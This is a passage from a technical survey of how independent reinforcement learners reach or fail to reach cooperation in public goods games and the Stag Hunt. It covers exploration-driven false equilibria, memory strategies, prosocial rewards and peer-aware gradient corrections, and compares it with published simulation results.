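How long cooperation takes to decline depends on the learning rule and the starting point. Suppose two players have 4 coins each, r = 1.5 and the step size is 0.1, so that keeping is always worth 1 more than contributing. Plain gradient ascent brings the probability of contributing to zero within ten rounds from any start. A softmax learner that starts at even odds needs about 1,080 rounds to get down to 1%, and one that starts at 99.9% needs about 10,100 rounds to get down to even odds. An experimenter who stopped the second softmax learner after 5,000 rounds would report near-total cooperation, even though cooperation is proven to collapse eventually in this game.

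Yet some independent learners keep contributing, and short runs are not the only reason. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions for several ways this can happen. Three are relevant to public goods games: the learners explore too little, they remember the last round, or the pot becomes less productive when players contribute less.

It helps to rewrite the two-player game at r = 1.5 as what game theorists call a donation game, in which cooperating costs the player c and gives the partner b. A contributed coin returns 0.75 to its owner, a net cost of c = 0.25, and gives the partner b = 0.75. Counting gains and losses relative to keeping the coin, the row player's payoffs are:

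| | Partner contributes | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| **Keep** | 0.75 | 0 |

Subtracting 4 from each payoff in the earlier r = 1.5 table and dividing the result by 4 gives these payoffs. For any two-player game with multiplier r, c is 1 − r/2 and b is r/2.

### Cooperating by mistake

Consider two Q-learners without memory, with ε = 0.1 and, for simplicity, γ = 0. Suppose both have a higher estimate for contributing than for keeping their coin. Each then contributes in 95% of rounds, so contributing earns 0.95 × 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.46 on average and keeping earns 0.71. But each learner keeps its coin in only one round out of twenty, so its estimate for keeping rises slowly. When that estimate overtakes the one for contributing, the learners switch to keeping.

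Now keeping earns only 0.04 on average, because the partner is keeping too. The learners' estimate for keeping falls quickly, since they update it in 19 rounds out of 20. Contributing now earns even less, −0.21, but they rarely try it, so their estimate for contributing still dates from when the partner contributed. The estimate for keeping soon falls below the estimate for contributing, and the learners go back to contributing.

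The two movements balance where both estimates are about 0.46. On the formula of Geng and colleagues, the learners there rate contributing higher 97% of the time, which works out to contributing in about 92% of rounds. This is a false equilibrium, since keeping is worth 0.25 more in every single round. (Their own term is "pseudo-equilibrium".) It exists when

ε < 1 − √(c/b),

which is about 0.42 in this game. With ε = 0.3 the contribution rate at the false equilibrium is down to about 74%. Above 0.42 the learners test both actions often enough for their estimates to keep pace with each other, and mutual keeping is the only outcome left.

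Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, had already proved the same threshold, 1 − √((2 − r)/r), for this game. At ε = 0.1, the false equilibrium exists for every r above about 1.1. They call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. The learners explore independently, but their errors are correlated because each one's payoff depends on what both did. The learners have no memory, so neither can reward or punish the other.

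Mutual keeping and the false equilibrium are both stable, so which one a pair reaches depends on its starting estimates. When exploration is rare, a pair that initially prefers to contribute ends at the false equilibrium. So does a pair that initially prefers to keep, provided its estimate for contributing is above the value of mutual keeping. It therefore matters whether payoffs include the endowment. If they do, mutual keeping pays 4 a round in the four-coin game, and initial estimates a little above zero are pessimistic. If payoffs count only gains and losses, mutual keeping pays 0, and the same estimates can be optimistic enough to lead to the false equilibrium.

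Both proofs assume that the two learners begin with identical estimates, which keeps their average paths identical. Banchio and Mantegazza find that without this assumption the system can be chaotic, although it fluctuates around a similar point.

They fix this by making a learner revise its estimates for all actions at the same speed, for instance by telling it what the other action would have earned. They prove that learners with uniform learning rates avoid these cycles and learn to play only undominated strategies. In the running example, such learners would soon estimate that keeping earns 0.25 more than contributing, and from then on would contribute only by accident.

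With ε = 0.1, each learner earns about 0.46 a round at the false equilibrium, but only 0.025 when both have accurate estimates and keep rather than contribute. Geng and colleagues set this case aside because it depends on insufficient exploration and biased estimates, and they look for conditions under which contributing really is the better action. I would not set it aside so quickly when predicting what deployed learners will do, because small exploration rates are the usual choice.

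### Remembering the last round

If each learner can see what both players did in the previous round, it has four states, a separate pair of estimates for each state, and 16 possible strategies. Geng and colleagues prove that a pair of strategies is stable under Q-learning if, in every state, the action each strategy prescribes is strictly better than the alternative, given the partner's strategy and the action's effect on later rounds. "Stable" means that learning returns to the strategies after a small disturbance to the estimates. The same test works for actor–critic learning, which combines value estimates with a policy gradient.

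As exploration becomes rare, only three strategies pass the test when both players use them. The first is always keeping, which game theorists call always defecting. The second is grim trigger, which in this setting contributes only after a round in which both players contributed. The third is win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, which contributes only after a round in which both players made the same choice.

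The strategy of always keeping passes at any discount factor. Grim trigger passes when γ > c/b, which is 1/3 here, the same threshold found for the running game.

Win-stay lose-shift returns to cooperation sooner after a player cheats, so it is stable only if players are more patient. If one player cheats, the actions differ and both keep in the next round. Their actions then match, so both contribute in the round after that. The cheat gets 0.75 and then 0, while contributing would have earned 0.5 in each round. Contributing is better when 0.5γ > 0.25, so γ must exceed 1/2, and the general condition is γ > c/(b − c). With two players, this can be met only if r is above 4/3. At r = 1.2, for example, win-stay lose-shift is not stable for any γ below 1, while the grim trigger still works for γ above 2/3.

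Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is missing from the list. Against a partner who copies, contributing lowers a learner's payoff by 0.25 now and raises it by 0.75 next round in all four states. A learner with γ above 1/3 therefore does best to always contribute, even right after the partner has kept, and one with γ below 1/3 does best to always keep. Copying is not the best reply in either case. If a learner drifts from copying to always contributing, its partner has a reason to keep, so unconditional contribution fails too.

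Garrido-Merchán seems to disagree, since in his prisoner's dilemma tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself when γ is at least 2/3. The same calculation for the running game gives a threshold of 1/3. But he compares payoffs along the path of play. Two tit-for-tat players who never deviate see only mutual contribution, so they act just like players who always contribute. Learners that explore do deviate, and they learn a value for each state they reach.

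Exploration also shifts the thresholds, and in the case of the grim trigger it adds an upper limit:

| | Rare exploration | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Always keep** | any γ | any γ |
| **Grim trigger** | γ above 0.33 | γ between 0.39 and 0.97 |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | γ above 0.50 | γ above 0.65 |

Patience normally helps, but grim trigger is stable only up to a limit on the discount factor. After a breakdown, two grim-trigger players start contributing again if both happen to contribute in the same round. A very patient learner would therefore keep contributing, at a loss of 0.25 per round, for the small chance that its partner's next random move restarts cooperation, and it would then no longer be playing grim trigger. Win-stay lose-shift has no such limit, but above an exploration rate of about 0.23 it is not stable in this game at any discount factor. The false equilibrium without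 memory persists up to almost twice that rate.

### How repetition makes a Stag Hunt

If the only choices are the grim trigger and always keeping, and each player picks one at the start, the repeated game has a familiar shape. With γ = 0.9 the total discounted payoffs to the row player are:

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 5 | −0.25 |
| **Always keep** | 0.75 | 0 |

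The grim trigger and always keeping are each the best reply to themselves, so this is a Stag Hunt, of the kind in which the hare hunter earns a little more when the partner hunts stag. A player loses 0.25 by wrongly trusting the partner and 4.25 by wrongly distrusting them, so the critical belief p\* is 0.25/4.5, or about 0.06. The grim trigger is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant by a wide margin, whereas defection was risk-dominant in Skyrms's example of this conversion.

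For a donation game the critical belief is p\* = c(1 − γ) / (γ(b − c)), which in the running game is (1 − γ)/(2γ). The discount factor therefore does the job that the lone-hunter payoff did in the Stag Hunt. Two learners that adjust their probability of choosing the grim trigger by plain gradient ascent have the same straight dividing line as before, so the areas follow directly:

| Discount factor (γ) | Critical belief (p\*) | Share of starting points that lead to the grim trigger |
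|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.93 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 99% |

Cooperation becomes possible at γ = 1/3, but it becomes likely only around γ = 1/2 for learners with evenly spread starting points. At γ = 0.35, for example, mutual grim trigger is already an equilibrium, but almost no pair of learners would reach it.

The last row of the table is not a forecast for Q-learners, because the table assumes that players choose between two complete strategies. A Q-learner with one round of memory instead adjusts four pairs of estimates, and it can learn what the grim trigger is worth only if its partner happens to be playing a compatible strategy at the time.

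Adding more strategies also changes the outcome. Geng and colleagues simulated a population choosing among 100 strategies in a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Each strategy had one probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and another after the partner defected. Starting from an even mixture, the population moved first to strategies close to always defecting, then to tit-for-tat, then to a generous version that cooperates after about a quarter of defections. After that it cycled between generous tit-for-tat, near-unconditional cooperation and a strategy that does roughly the opposite of tit-for-tat. Cooperation stayed close to 100% during the cycle, although no single strategy lasted.

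### When keeping coins damages the pot

Contributing today can also raise later rewards by changing the environment, even if players remember nothing about each other. In another model from Geng and colleagues, groups of k players play a game in which the pot is multiplied by r_A when the environment is prosperous and by a lower r_B when it is degraded. A prosperous environment degrades with a probability equal to the share of players who keep their coins, and a degraded one recovers only if everybody contributes. Players see only which condition the environment is in.

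Contributing in both conditions is stable, when exploration is rare, if

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B),

with the side condition that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. Geng and colleagues use r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999 in their simulations. The side condition holds, since 0.999 × 1.6 is about 1.6, and the limit on group size is about 4.4. With a fixed multiplier of 2.8, contributing would pay only in a pair. A pot that can degrade extends this to groups of three and four.

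With four players holding one coin each, a contributor in the prosperous condition gets back 2.8/4 = 0.7, so contributing costs 0.3. Keeping the coin raises the chance of degradation by one quarter. If everyone contributes afterwards, the damage lasts one round and costs each player 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6, so the expected loss from keeping the coin is about 0.4, more than the cost of contributing. With five players, contributing costs 0.44 but the expected loss from keeping the coin is only 0.32, so cooperation breaks down.

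The side condition concerns the degraded environment. A player who contributes there gives up 1 − r_B/k, while one who keeps the contribution rules out recovery for another round, so players contribute if 1 − r_B/k is less than γ(r_A − r_B). The left-hand side is always below 1, so the condition holds for every group size when γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. Otherwise, it needs to be checked separately. With three players and γ = 0.3, the main formula gives a limit of 3.28, which suggests that cooperation is stable. But in the degraded environment, a contributor would give up 0.6 for a future gain worth only 0.48, so nobody would help to restore the pot.

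Unconditional contribution can be stable here, but it never is in the repeated game with a fixed multiplier. Contributing prevents damage in one condition and repairs it in the other, so a player has a reason to contribute in both.

Players can also contribute while the environment is prosperous and stop once it degrades. This resembles the grim trigger, with a permanently ruined pot as the punishment. At γ = 0.999, the formula allows groups of up to 1,800, but that figure assumes practically no exploration. With ε = 0.01, about nine members of a group that size would keep their coins by accident in each round. The pot would last about 200 rounds on average, and all 1,800 players would never again contribute at once.

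### Whether learners get there

These are all conditions for cooperation to survive once it exists. Like the local convergence theorems for the Stag Hunt, they don't show whether learners reach it. Always keeping, the grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift are all stable in the running game when γ = 0.9 and exploration is rare. Everyone keeping is also stable in the degrading public goods game whenever k is above r_A.

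*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves that Q-learners that start out always defecting can end up playing win-stay lose-shift, if their initial estimates are optimistic in the right places. In the simplest case, without exploration, the conditions for the running game at γ = 0.9 are that the estimate for contributing after mutual keeping starts between 0 and 2.37, and the estimate for contributing after mutual contribution starts between 2.37 and 5. The estimate for keeping after mutual keeping must also start below the estimate for contributing after mutual contribution.

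Suppose that after mutual keeping, both players value keeping at 2 and contributing at 1, and that after mutual contribution, they value keeping at 4 and contributing at 3. Both keep and earn nothing, so the estimate of 2 falls. Once it drops below 1, they contribute, but they keep in the next round because 4 is still higher than 3. While they alternate like this, keeping after mutual contribution is worth only 2.37, so the estimate of 4 falls below 3, and from then on they contribute every round. If they had valued contributing after mutual keeping below 0, the true value of mutual keeping, they would never have contributed.

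Both players share one table of estimates. Without exploration they always make the same choice, so neither ever loses 0.25 by contributing alone. Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to small positive exploration rates, where a player sometimes contributes alone, but the two players still learn as one. Independent learners would have to switch to contributing at nearly the same time without a shared table. The theorem shows that a path out of mutual defection exists, but it is much weaker evidence that two separate learners would take it.

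Learners that never stop exploring eventually leave every outcome, so "reaching" an outcome can't mean staying there permanently. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) study two separate learners with one round of memory and a constant exploration rate. They prove that, if the learning rate is small enough, the pair keeps returning to every combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to some strategy the other could play. Cooperation can then be measured by the share of time the pair spends cooperating, which they estimate with a rule of thumb rather than a proof.

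The rule uses the gap between a learner's two estimates in its most fragile state, where bad luck is most likely to reverse them. For always keeping in the running game, the gap is 0.25 in every state. For win-stay lose-shift, it is 0.5γ − 0.25 after matching moves, which is below 0.25 for any discount factor γ below 1. At γ = 0.9, for example, it is 0.20. The rule therefore predicts that always keeping outlasts win-stay lose-shift at every discount factor below 1, even though win-stay lose-shift is stable from γ = 1/2 upwards and earns 0.5 a round instead of nothing.

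The running game is a borderline case. As exploration becomes rare, the two-player rule becomes γ > (2 − r)/(r − 1). No discount factor satisfies this at r = 1.5, but any above 0.67 does at r = 1.6, and any above 0.25 does at r = 1.8. Geng and colleagues started simulated learners at always defecting and saw them move to win-stay lose-shift. They used b = 5 and c = 1, which corresponds to r = 1.67, and γ = 0.999, well inside the cooperative region. They attribute the escape from defection to sampling noise, which they find also helps learners escape it in the Stag Hunt.

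Meylahn and Schäfer checked their rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, running each for 200 million rounds from ten starting points. The rule separated mostly cooperative from mostly defecting cases well, scoring between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and a constant guess gets at most 0.5. The grim trigger hardly ever appeared, even though its stability condition is the easiest of the cooperative ones to meet and it is the standard textbook explanation of cooperation in repeated games. This is a good reason not to treat a stability threshold as a prediction.

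### What a cooperation rate measures

The stability conditions give solid support to Garrido-Merchán's objection that a reported cooperation rate may reflect the experimenter's choice of memory and discount factor more than the algorithm, since each form of cooperation that relies on memory has its own threshold for γ. He extends the objection to network design, because comparing an agent that has recurrent memory with one that has none measures what the two policies can express and gives little evidence of how well either learns. He also points out that, because of the folk theorem, finding that agents reached an equilibrium in a repeated game is almost uninformative.

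His list of possible explanations is too short, however. Q-learners without memory can contribute in 92% of rounds at the false equilibrium. Patience doesn't explain this either, because the discount factor γ does not appear in the threshold for that equilibrium. Contribution there depends on the exploration rate, the initial estimates and how quickly the learner updates its estimates for actions it seldom takes. An experimenter can tell this kind of cooperation from the kind that relies on memory by freezing one learner and retraining the other against it. The retrained learner would find that it earns more by keeping its endowment if the frozen partner was at the false equilibrium, but would go on contributing if the partner played win-stay lose-shift and γ was safely above the threshold for that strategy.

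Even with memory and the discount factor fixed at values that allow cooperation, several outcomes are still stable, and the learning rule helps determine which one the agents reach. If two algorithms reach different cooperation rates with the same memory, discount factor, exploration schedule and starting estimates, the difference comes from the algorithms themselves, but few comparisons hold all of these constant.

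## Simulations of the Stag Hunt

Simulations can directly check the predictions about the Stag Hunt by counting how many pairs end up hunting stag together. The results agree well with the counts predicted from the critical belief p\* when the learners follow their average gradient, but less well when single lucky or unlucky rounds can change a learner's behaviour a lot. Some experimenters also change one part of the learner and run it again from the same starting points to test what causes pairs to fail.

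### Ordinary pairs

Shcherbinin and colleagues ran policy gradient from every point on a 21 × 21 grid of the two learners' starting probabilities of hunting stag. The learners reached stag in 27.0% of cases. Exact softmax policy gradient would give that share if the critical belief, the probability of the other learner hunting stag above which stag is the better choice, were close to 0.7. Hare is therefore risk-dominant, and the learners reach stag only from one corner of the grid. Two smaller batches with different random seeds gave 27 successes in 100 runs and 25 in 80 (31%). The difference is noise, since the 95% confidence interval for 27 in 100 runs is 19% to 36%.

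*Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each hunter picks a level of commitment to the stag, from 0 for pure hare to 1 for pure stag. With pure choices, a joint stag hunt yields 3, hare yields 1.6 and hunting stag alone yields nothing. A penalty grows as a hunter moves away from half commitment, so neither hunter makes a pure choice at the two stable equilibria. The hunters' commitments are 0.89 and 0.64 at the stag equilibrium and 0.03 and 0.34 at the hare equilibrium. The learners follow the exact gradient of their own payoffs, with no sampling noise. They reached the stag equilibrium from 36 of 81 starting points on a 9 × 9 grid and the hare equilibrium from the other 45.

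The critical belief for these payoffs is 1.6/3, or 0.53. The pair ends at stag from 36 of the 81 starting points, or 44%. The straight dividing line from the proofs gives the same share for two equal learners, but the match is partly a coincidence because these hunters are far from equal. One weights the catch by 1 and the other by only 0.015, so the high-stakes hunter reacts strongly to its partner and the low-stakes hunter hardly reacts at all. The equations show that, wherever the high-stakes hunter starts, the pair ends at stag if the low-stakes hunter starts at a commitment of 0.625 or more, and at hare otherwise. The critical belief still sets this cutoff, but the cutoff applies only to the low-stakes hunter's start. Four of the nine grid values are at least 0.625, and each is paired with nine starts for the high-stakes hunter, which gives 36.

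*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) found that pairs of Q-learners without memory settled on hare, even though neither equilibrium was risk-dominant. Joint stag paid 3, hunting stag alone 0, hunting hare beside a stag hunter 2, and joint hare 1, which puts p\* at one half. The learners used a learning rate of 0.01 and an exploration rate that started at 0.3 and fell during 50,000 rounds. They measured each reward against their long-run average instead of discounting future rewards.

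The same Q-learner did learn to hunt stag when its partner was a program that knew the payoffs and always hunted stag. So it could learn what stag was worth, and its failure to do so came from being paired with another learner. One possible reason the learners favour hare is that stag rewards vary more, between 0 and 3, while hare rewards vary between 1 and 2. After a run of bad luck with stag, a learner stops trying it and its low estimate goes uncorrected for a long time, whereas an estimate that is too high is soon corrected because the learner hunts stag more often.

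When Waldner and colleagues let the learners see the last two rounds, each learner hunted stag about half the time. This is the mixed equilibrium of the game, which gradient learners should almost never reach. However, the program makes a learner randomise whenever its estimates for stag and hare are within 0.1 of each other, and these estimates had become equal. This rule may therefore be holding the learners at a point they would otherwise have left.

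### Slow learners and careless learners

*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that pairs of learners end up hunting stag together more often when they learn slowly. In its model, hunting hare always yields 1, hunting stag together yields more, and hunting stag alone yields 0. Both players start out equally likely to choose stag or hare, and neither knows the payoffs. The simulations covered a range of payoffs for the joint stag hunt, with 1,000 pairs at each setting playing for up to 100,000 rounds.

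When the payoff for stag was 4, two players with the fastest learning rate (α = 1) reached stag in about half of the runs. When both had α = 0.1, they reached it in about 90%. Pairs with one slow and one fast learner also reached stag more often than two fast learners.

The 50% is the surprising number here. At a stag payoff of 4 the critical belief is only 0.25, so stag is risk-dominant as well as better paid. Exact gradient learners that started at 50:50 would reach it every time. To see why these learners often don't, it helps to look at their update rule. After N rounds, a player who has just chosen an action raises its probability p of choosing that action again:

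p ← p + α (1 − p) × (total reward from that action so far) / (4N).

Dividing by 4, the largest possible payoff, keeps p between 0 and 1. Suppose α = 1 and both players hunt stag in the first round. Each one's probability of stag rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 4/4 = 1, and they hunt stag forever. This happens to a quarter of pairs. If a player hunts hare in the first round, its probability of stag drops to 0.375, and a few more rounds of hare make another joint stag hunt unlikely. A player who hunts stag alone stays at 0.5. The first few rounds therefore determine the outcome for most pairs.

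With α = 0.1, a joint stag hunt in the first round raises a player's probability of choosing stag only from 0.5 to 0.55, and choosing hare lowers it only to 0.4875. Because each round has little effect, the pair follows the average change more closely. At 50:50 the average change is towards stag, because the probability rises by 0.05 a quarter of the time and falls by 0.0125 half the time.

The luck of the first rounds better explains why the fast learners break even, at 50%, when stag pays 4 than the reason given in the paper. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* argues that stag has to pay four times as much as hare because both players choose stag by chance in only one round out of four. But a player collects the hare reward only in the half of rounds when it hunts hare. After correcting for this, the average first step favours stag as soon as it pays more than twice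 as much as hare, which is also where p\* falls below one half.

Slow learning helps a pair follow the average path, so the same arithmetic suggests that it leads to stag only if that path does. If the payoff for stag were only 1.5 times the payoff for hare, the average step from 50:50 would be towards hare. Slow learners would then reach hare more reliably than fast learners, who would still jump to stag in the first round a quarter of the time.

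This rule also differs from Q-learning in ways that make the result hard to transfer. The players reinforce an action according to its total reward rather than estimating its value per try, so an action is reinforced more strongly simply because it has been used more often. Failure also never counts against an action. If a player with α = 0.1 hunts stag successfully in round one and alone in round two, its probability of hunting stag rises both times, from 0.5 to 0.55 and then to about 0.57. A Q-learner with the same learning rate and γ = 0 that valued stag at 4 would cut its estimate to 3.6 after the lone hunt. The Q-learners that settled on hare in the experiment by Waldner and colleagues had a learning rate of 0.01, although their payoffs were less favourable to stag.

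Errors also helped the fast learners. In these runs, each player picked an action and then, with a fixed probability, did the opposite. At a stag payoff of 4 and α = 1, the best error rates were between 0.2 and 0.3 for both players. Errors give a pair drifting towards hare more chances to hunt stag together by accident, and one joint success is worth four hares. Higher rates made behaviour too erratic to learn from. With α = 0.1, the useful range widened to between 0 and about 0.5.

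Stag is risk-dominant at this payoff, so this result agrees with the mistake-counting proofs, in which rare errors favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. It does not show that errors help cooperation in every Stag Hunt.

The reported probabilities also describe what the players intend, before any error. With an error rate of 0.25, two players who always intend to hunt stag would both do so in only 56% of rounds. Each would earn 2.5 per round on average, compared with 1 from always hunting hare and 4 from hunting stag without errors.

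### Caring about the partner's reward

If pairs end at hare because hunting stag alone is too costly, a learner that feels this cost less should reach stag more often. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this idea in 2017, and their work is now part of the history of the field, though the theorem at its centre still applies. They gave a learner a "prosocial" reward:

(1 − w) × own reward + w × partner's reward.

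A selfish learner has w = 0, and a learner with w = 0.5 counts both rewards equally. They prove that raising either player's w enlarges the basin of attraction of stag. Above some value of w no greater than 1, stag becomes the only outcome that attracts learners from inside the square.

The proof works through the critical belief. In the running game, where g is the payoff for hunting stag alone, a learner with weight w prefers stag when its partner hunts stag with a probability above

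p\* = (1 − w)(1 − g) / (2 − g).

When hunting stag alone pays g = −1, a selfish learner does better by hunting stag only if its partner does so with probability above 2/3. For a prosocial learner that gives its partner's payoff a weight of w = 0.5, this threshold falls to 1/3. Hunting stag alone reduces the prosocial learner's reward less because its partner still gets a hare. Hunting hare while the partner hunts stag also becomes less rewarding, since the partner then gets −1.

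The theorem doesn't say how much one prosocial learner helps, but the dividing line for plain gradient ascent does. The pair reaches stag when their starting probabilities add up to more than the sum of their two critical beliefs:

| | Share of starting points that lead to stag at g = −1 | Values of g at which a 50:50 start leads to stag |
|---|---|---|
| **Both selfish** | 22% | above 0 |
| **One prosocial (w = 0.5)** | 50% | above −1 |
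| **Both prosocial (w = 0.5)** | 78% | any |

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained softmax policy gradient learners on this game from random starts, varying g. Selfish pairs did badly when hunting alone was heavily penalized. Making one learner prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, though it didn't guarantee that both would hunt stag. One may be enough because, as the table shows, for learners that start near 50:50, the second prosocial learner changes the outcome only when g is −1 or lower.

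A developer who controls only one of the two agents may therefore want to make it prosocial for selfish reasons. But this depends on the partner learning in response. Suppose g is −1 and the partner always hunts stag 40% of the time. The prosocial agent will hunt stag, because 40% exceeds its critical belief of 1/3, and earn an average of 0.2 per round, whereas hunting hare would have earned it 1. The agent can also lose out if the game is not a Stag Hunt. In the two-player public goods game at r = 1.5, it would contribute while a selfish partner free-rode.

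Peysakhovich and Lerer describe both of these dangers and also point out that when an agent has little influence over its partner's reward, including that reward in its own mostly adds noise, which slows learning. They avoided values of w above 0.5 because an agent with a higher w might accept a loss larger than its partner's gain.

### More than two hunters

A single prosocial agent helps some groups much more than others, depending on who plays with whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five learners on a network, where each chose one action per round and played it against all of its neighbours. In a star network, where four outer agents each play only with the central agent, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group hunted stag. In a fully connected network, where everyone plays with everyone else, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

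At g = −1, stag is the best choice only if an agent's partners hunt stag more than two thirds of the time. Suppose one agent always hunts stag. If it is at the centre of the star, every outer agent's only partner always hunts stag, so stag is the best choice for all of them. In the fully connected network, it is only a quarter of each other agent's partners. The remaining partners would have to hunt stag more than 56% of the time to reach the threshold, so a group that started at 50:50 would still drift to hare.

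Their weak-link game was harder still. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each one receives

A × (lowest effort in the group) − (own effort).

When A is above 1, any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and the best one is for everyone to choose 5. Over 100 runs, the group coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium even when A was high and all five players were prosocial.

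The lowest effort is very sensitive to group size. If the other four players choose at random, there is a 48% chance that all of them choose at least 1, but only about a 1 in 1,300 chance that all of them choose 5. Raising one's effort from 4 to 5 would then be worthwhile only if A were above about 1,300. Prosocial rewards do little to change this. Everyone already benefits equally from a higher minimum, so caring about the group doesn't increase that benefit and only reduces the penalty for a player's own effort. In the experiment, prosocial players mixed their own reward with the group average. With equal weights, each unit of effort lowers such a player's reward by 0.6 instead of 1, and the required A is still nearly 800.

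The prosocial learners needed to know their partners' rewards in every round, but not their partners' policies or learning rules. Learning in a pair with a prosocial member is therefore not fully independent. Peysakhovich and Lerer then tested prosocial neural networks in grid worlds and a version of Pong.

### Anticipating how the partner will learn

An ordinary policy gradient learner treats its partner's current policy as fixed, even though hunting stag now makes stag more attractive to the partner later. Shcherbinin and colleagues tested an existing algorithm, Meta-MAPG, that accounts for this influence. Each learner looks a limited number of updates ahead and adds two corrections to its ordinary gradient. The own-learning correction accounts for how its current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning correction accounts for how that policy affects its partner's later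 updates.

On the same 21 × 21 grid, the share of cases that reached stag rose from 27.0% to 42.6%. They then ran the corrections separately, over 100 paired runs in which each version started from the same seed:

| | Runs that reached stag |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary policy gradient** | 27% |
| **Own-learning correction only** | 27% |
| **Peer-learning correction only** | 42% |
| **Both corrections** | 42% |

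All of the gain comes from the peer-learning correction. The same pattern appeared in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where 8% of runs became cooperative with either ordinary policy gradient or the own-learning correction alone, 32% with the peer-learning correction alone, and 37% with both corrections.

In the running game at g = −1, the ordinary slopes are again 3p₂ − 2 for learner 1 and 3p₁ − 2 for learner 2, where p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities of hunting stag. If learner 1 raises p₁ a little, learner 2's next step towards stag grows by 3η times that amount, where η is the step size. Each unit increase in p₂ raises learner 1's expected payoff by 3p₁. Looking one step ahead therefore adds 9ηp₁, which is never negative, to learner 1's slope.

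Suppose both learners start at 0.6 and η is 0.05. The ordinary slope is −0.2, so ordinary learners drift to hare. The correction adds 0.27, which makes the slope positive, so the pair moves to stag instead. If both learners start at the same value, the correction lowers the threshold for reaching stag from 0.67 to about 0.58.

Shcherbinin and colleagues checked this direction on their grid by scoring how closely the first peer-learning correction pointed towards joint stag. The average score was 0.83, where 1 means exactly towards it. At 72 of the 441 grid points, Meta-MAPG succeeded in at least half of its runs and ordinary policy gradient in fewer than half, and there were no grid points where the reverse happened. The 72 points lay along the old dividing line, where a small push is enough to change the outcome.

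They also ruled out larger steps as the explanation for Meta-MAPG's advantage. When they raised the learning rate of ordinary policy gradient to match, it reached stag in only 27.2% of cases, compared with 43.3% for Meta-MAPG. Increasing the weight on Meta-MAPG's corrections steadily raised its share, to 62.8% at the highest weight they tried.

The peer-learning correction doesn't vanish at an equilibrium, so leaving it on can pull the learners to a nearby point that isn't an equilibrium of the original game. Shcherbinin and colleagues prove that if the correction fades out after the learners have entered the basin, ordinary policy gradient takes them to the true equilibrium. Fading it out made no visible difference in the Stag Hunt. Over 80 runs, 42.5% of pairs reached stag with the correction faded out and 41.25% with it left on.

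To compute the correction, a learner needs its partner's current policy and information about how that policy will respond to new experience, which depends on the partner's rewards. The peer-aware learner needs much more information than a prosocial learner, but it still maximises only its own reward.

### Redesigning both players' updates

Mahesh and colleagues' method reached stag from all 81 starting points, compared with 36 for ordinary gradient learning in the same game. It multiplies the two players' gradients by a matrix before each step. Both gradients are zero at an equilibrium and stay zero after the multiplication, so the stag and hare equilibria do not move. But the matrix can change whether players near an equilibrium move toward it or away from it. Mahesh and colleagues blended two matrices, one that keeps stag attracting and one that makes hare repelling, according to how far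 the players are from each equilibrium.

This is the least independent of the three approaches. The designer has to know where both equilibria are and how each player's gradient responds to both players' choices. During training, the players need to know their joint position, and each one's step depends partly on the other's gradient. Near the hare equilibrium, players can therefore move against their own immediate interest. The designer also chooses in advance which equilibrium the players should reach. The conditions in the proof hold at both equilibria of this game, so the same method could send every pair to hare.

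A negative result in the same paper matters more for independent learners than the 81 successes. Mahesh and colleagues prove that if each of two players adjusts a single number and can only rescale its own step, no rescaling can make a stable equilibrium like hare repel them. Different learning rates can move the boundary between the basins, as the unequal stakes do in the paper's game, but pairs that start close enough to hare will still end there.

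### Where the percentages come from

The stag shares in these experiments range from almost none to all, and much of the spread comes from choices the experimenters made before learning began. For example, the 27.0% that Shcherbinin and colleagues found for ordinary pairs measures the size of a basin of attraction on an even grid, so it doesn't estimate how often policy gradient learners cooperate.

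Comparisons between algorithms are more reliable when they use the same payoffs and starting points. The test that separated the two corrections in Meta-MAPG is good evidence that anticipating the partner's learning causes more pairs to reach stag in that game. But the size of the improvement depends on the starting points, because the gain of about 16 percentage points comes from pairs that started near the dividing line. If all pairs had started close to hare, there would have been no gain, and if all had started just below the line, the correction might have brought every pair to stag.

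It is also hard to know whether a gain in a two-action game will carry over to a larger one. Shcherbinin and colleagues tried their corrections on neural networks in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks must work together to deliver soup. Learners with only the peer-learning correction had the highest average score, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for ordinary independent learners. But the median score was zero for every method, and the higher average came from one run out of 25, which scored 117.

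## Simulations of public goods games as the multiplier varies

Exact gradient learners in the one-shot public goods game provably switch from keeping to contributing as r passes the break-even point, r = n. Experimenters usually look for this switch in simulation by sweeping r. They fix the group size n, train a fresh population at each of many values of r, and record what share of the population contributes at the end. The threshold is the value of r at which contribution rises sharply.

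A threshold in r is hard to interpret without the group size, since contributing raises a player's own payoff at r = 3 in a pair but not in a group of five. Dividing r by the group size n puts the studies on one scale, where contributing breaks even at 1. Most of the studies below use groups of five, so a threshold of r = 4 is a ratio of 0.8. If the threshold ratio is below 1, the learners contribute even though it lowers their own payoff in that round, and the experimenter has to find out why.

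### Neighbours on a grid

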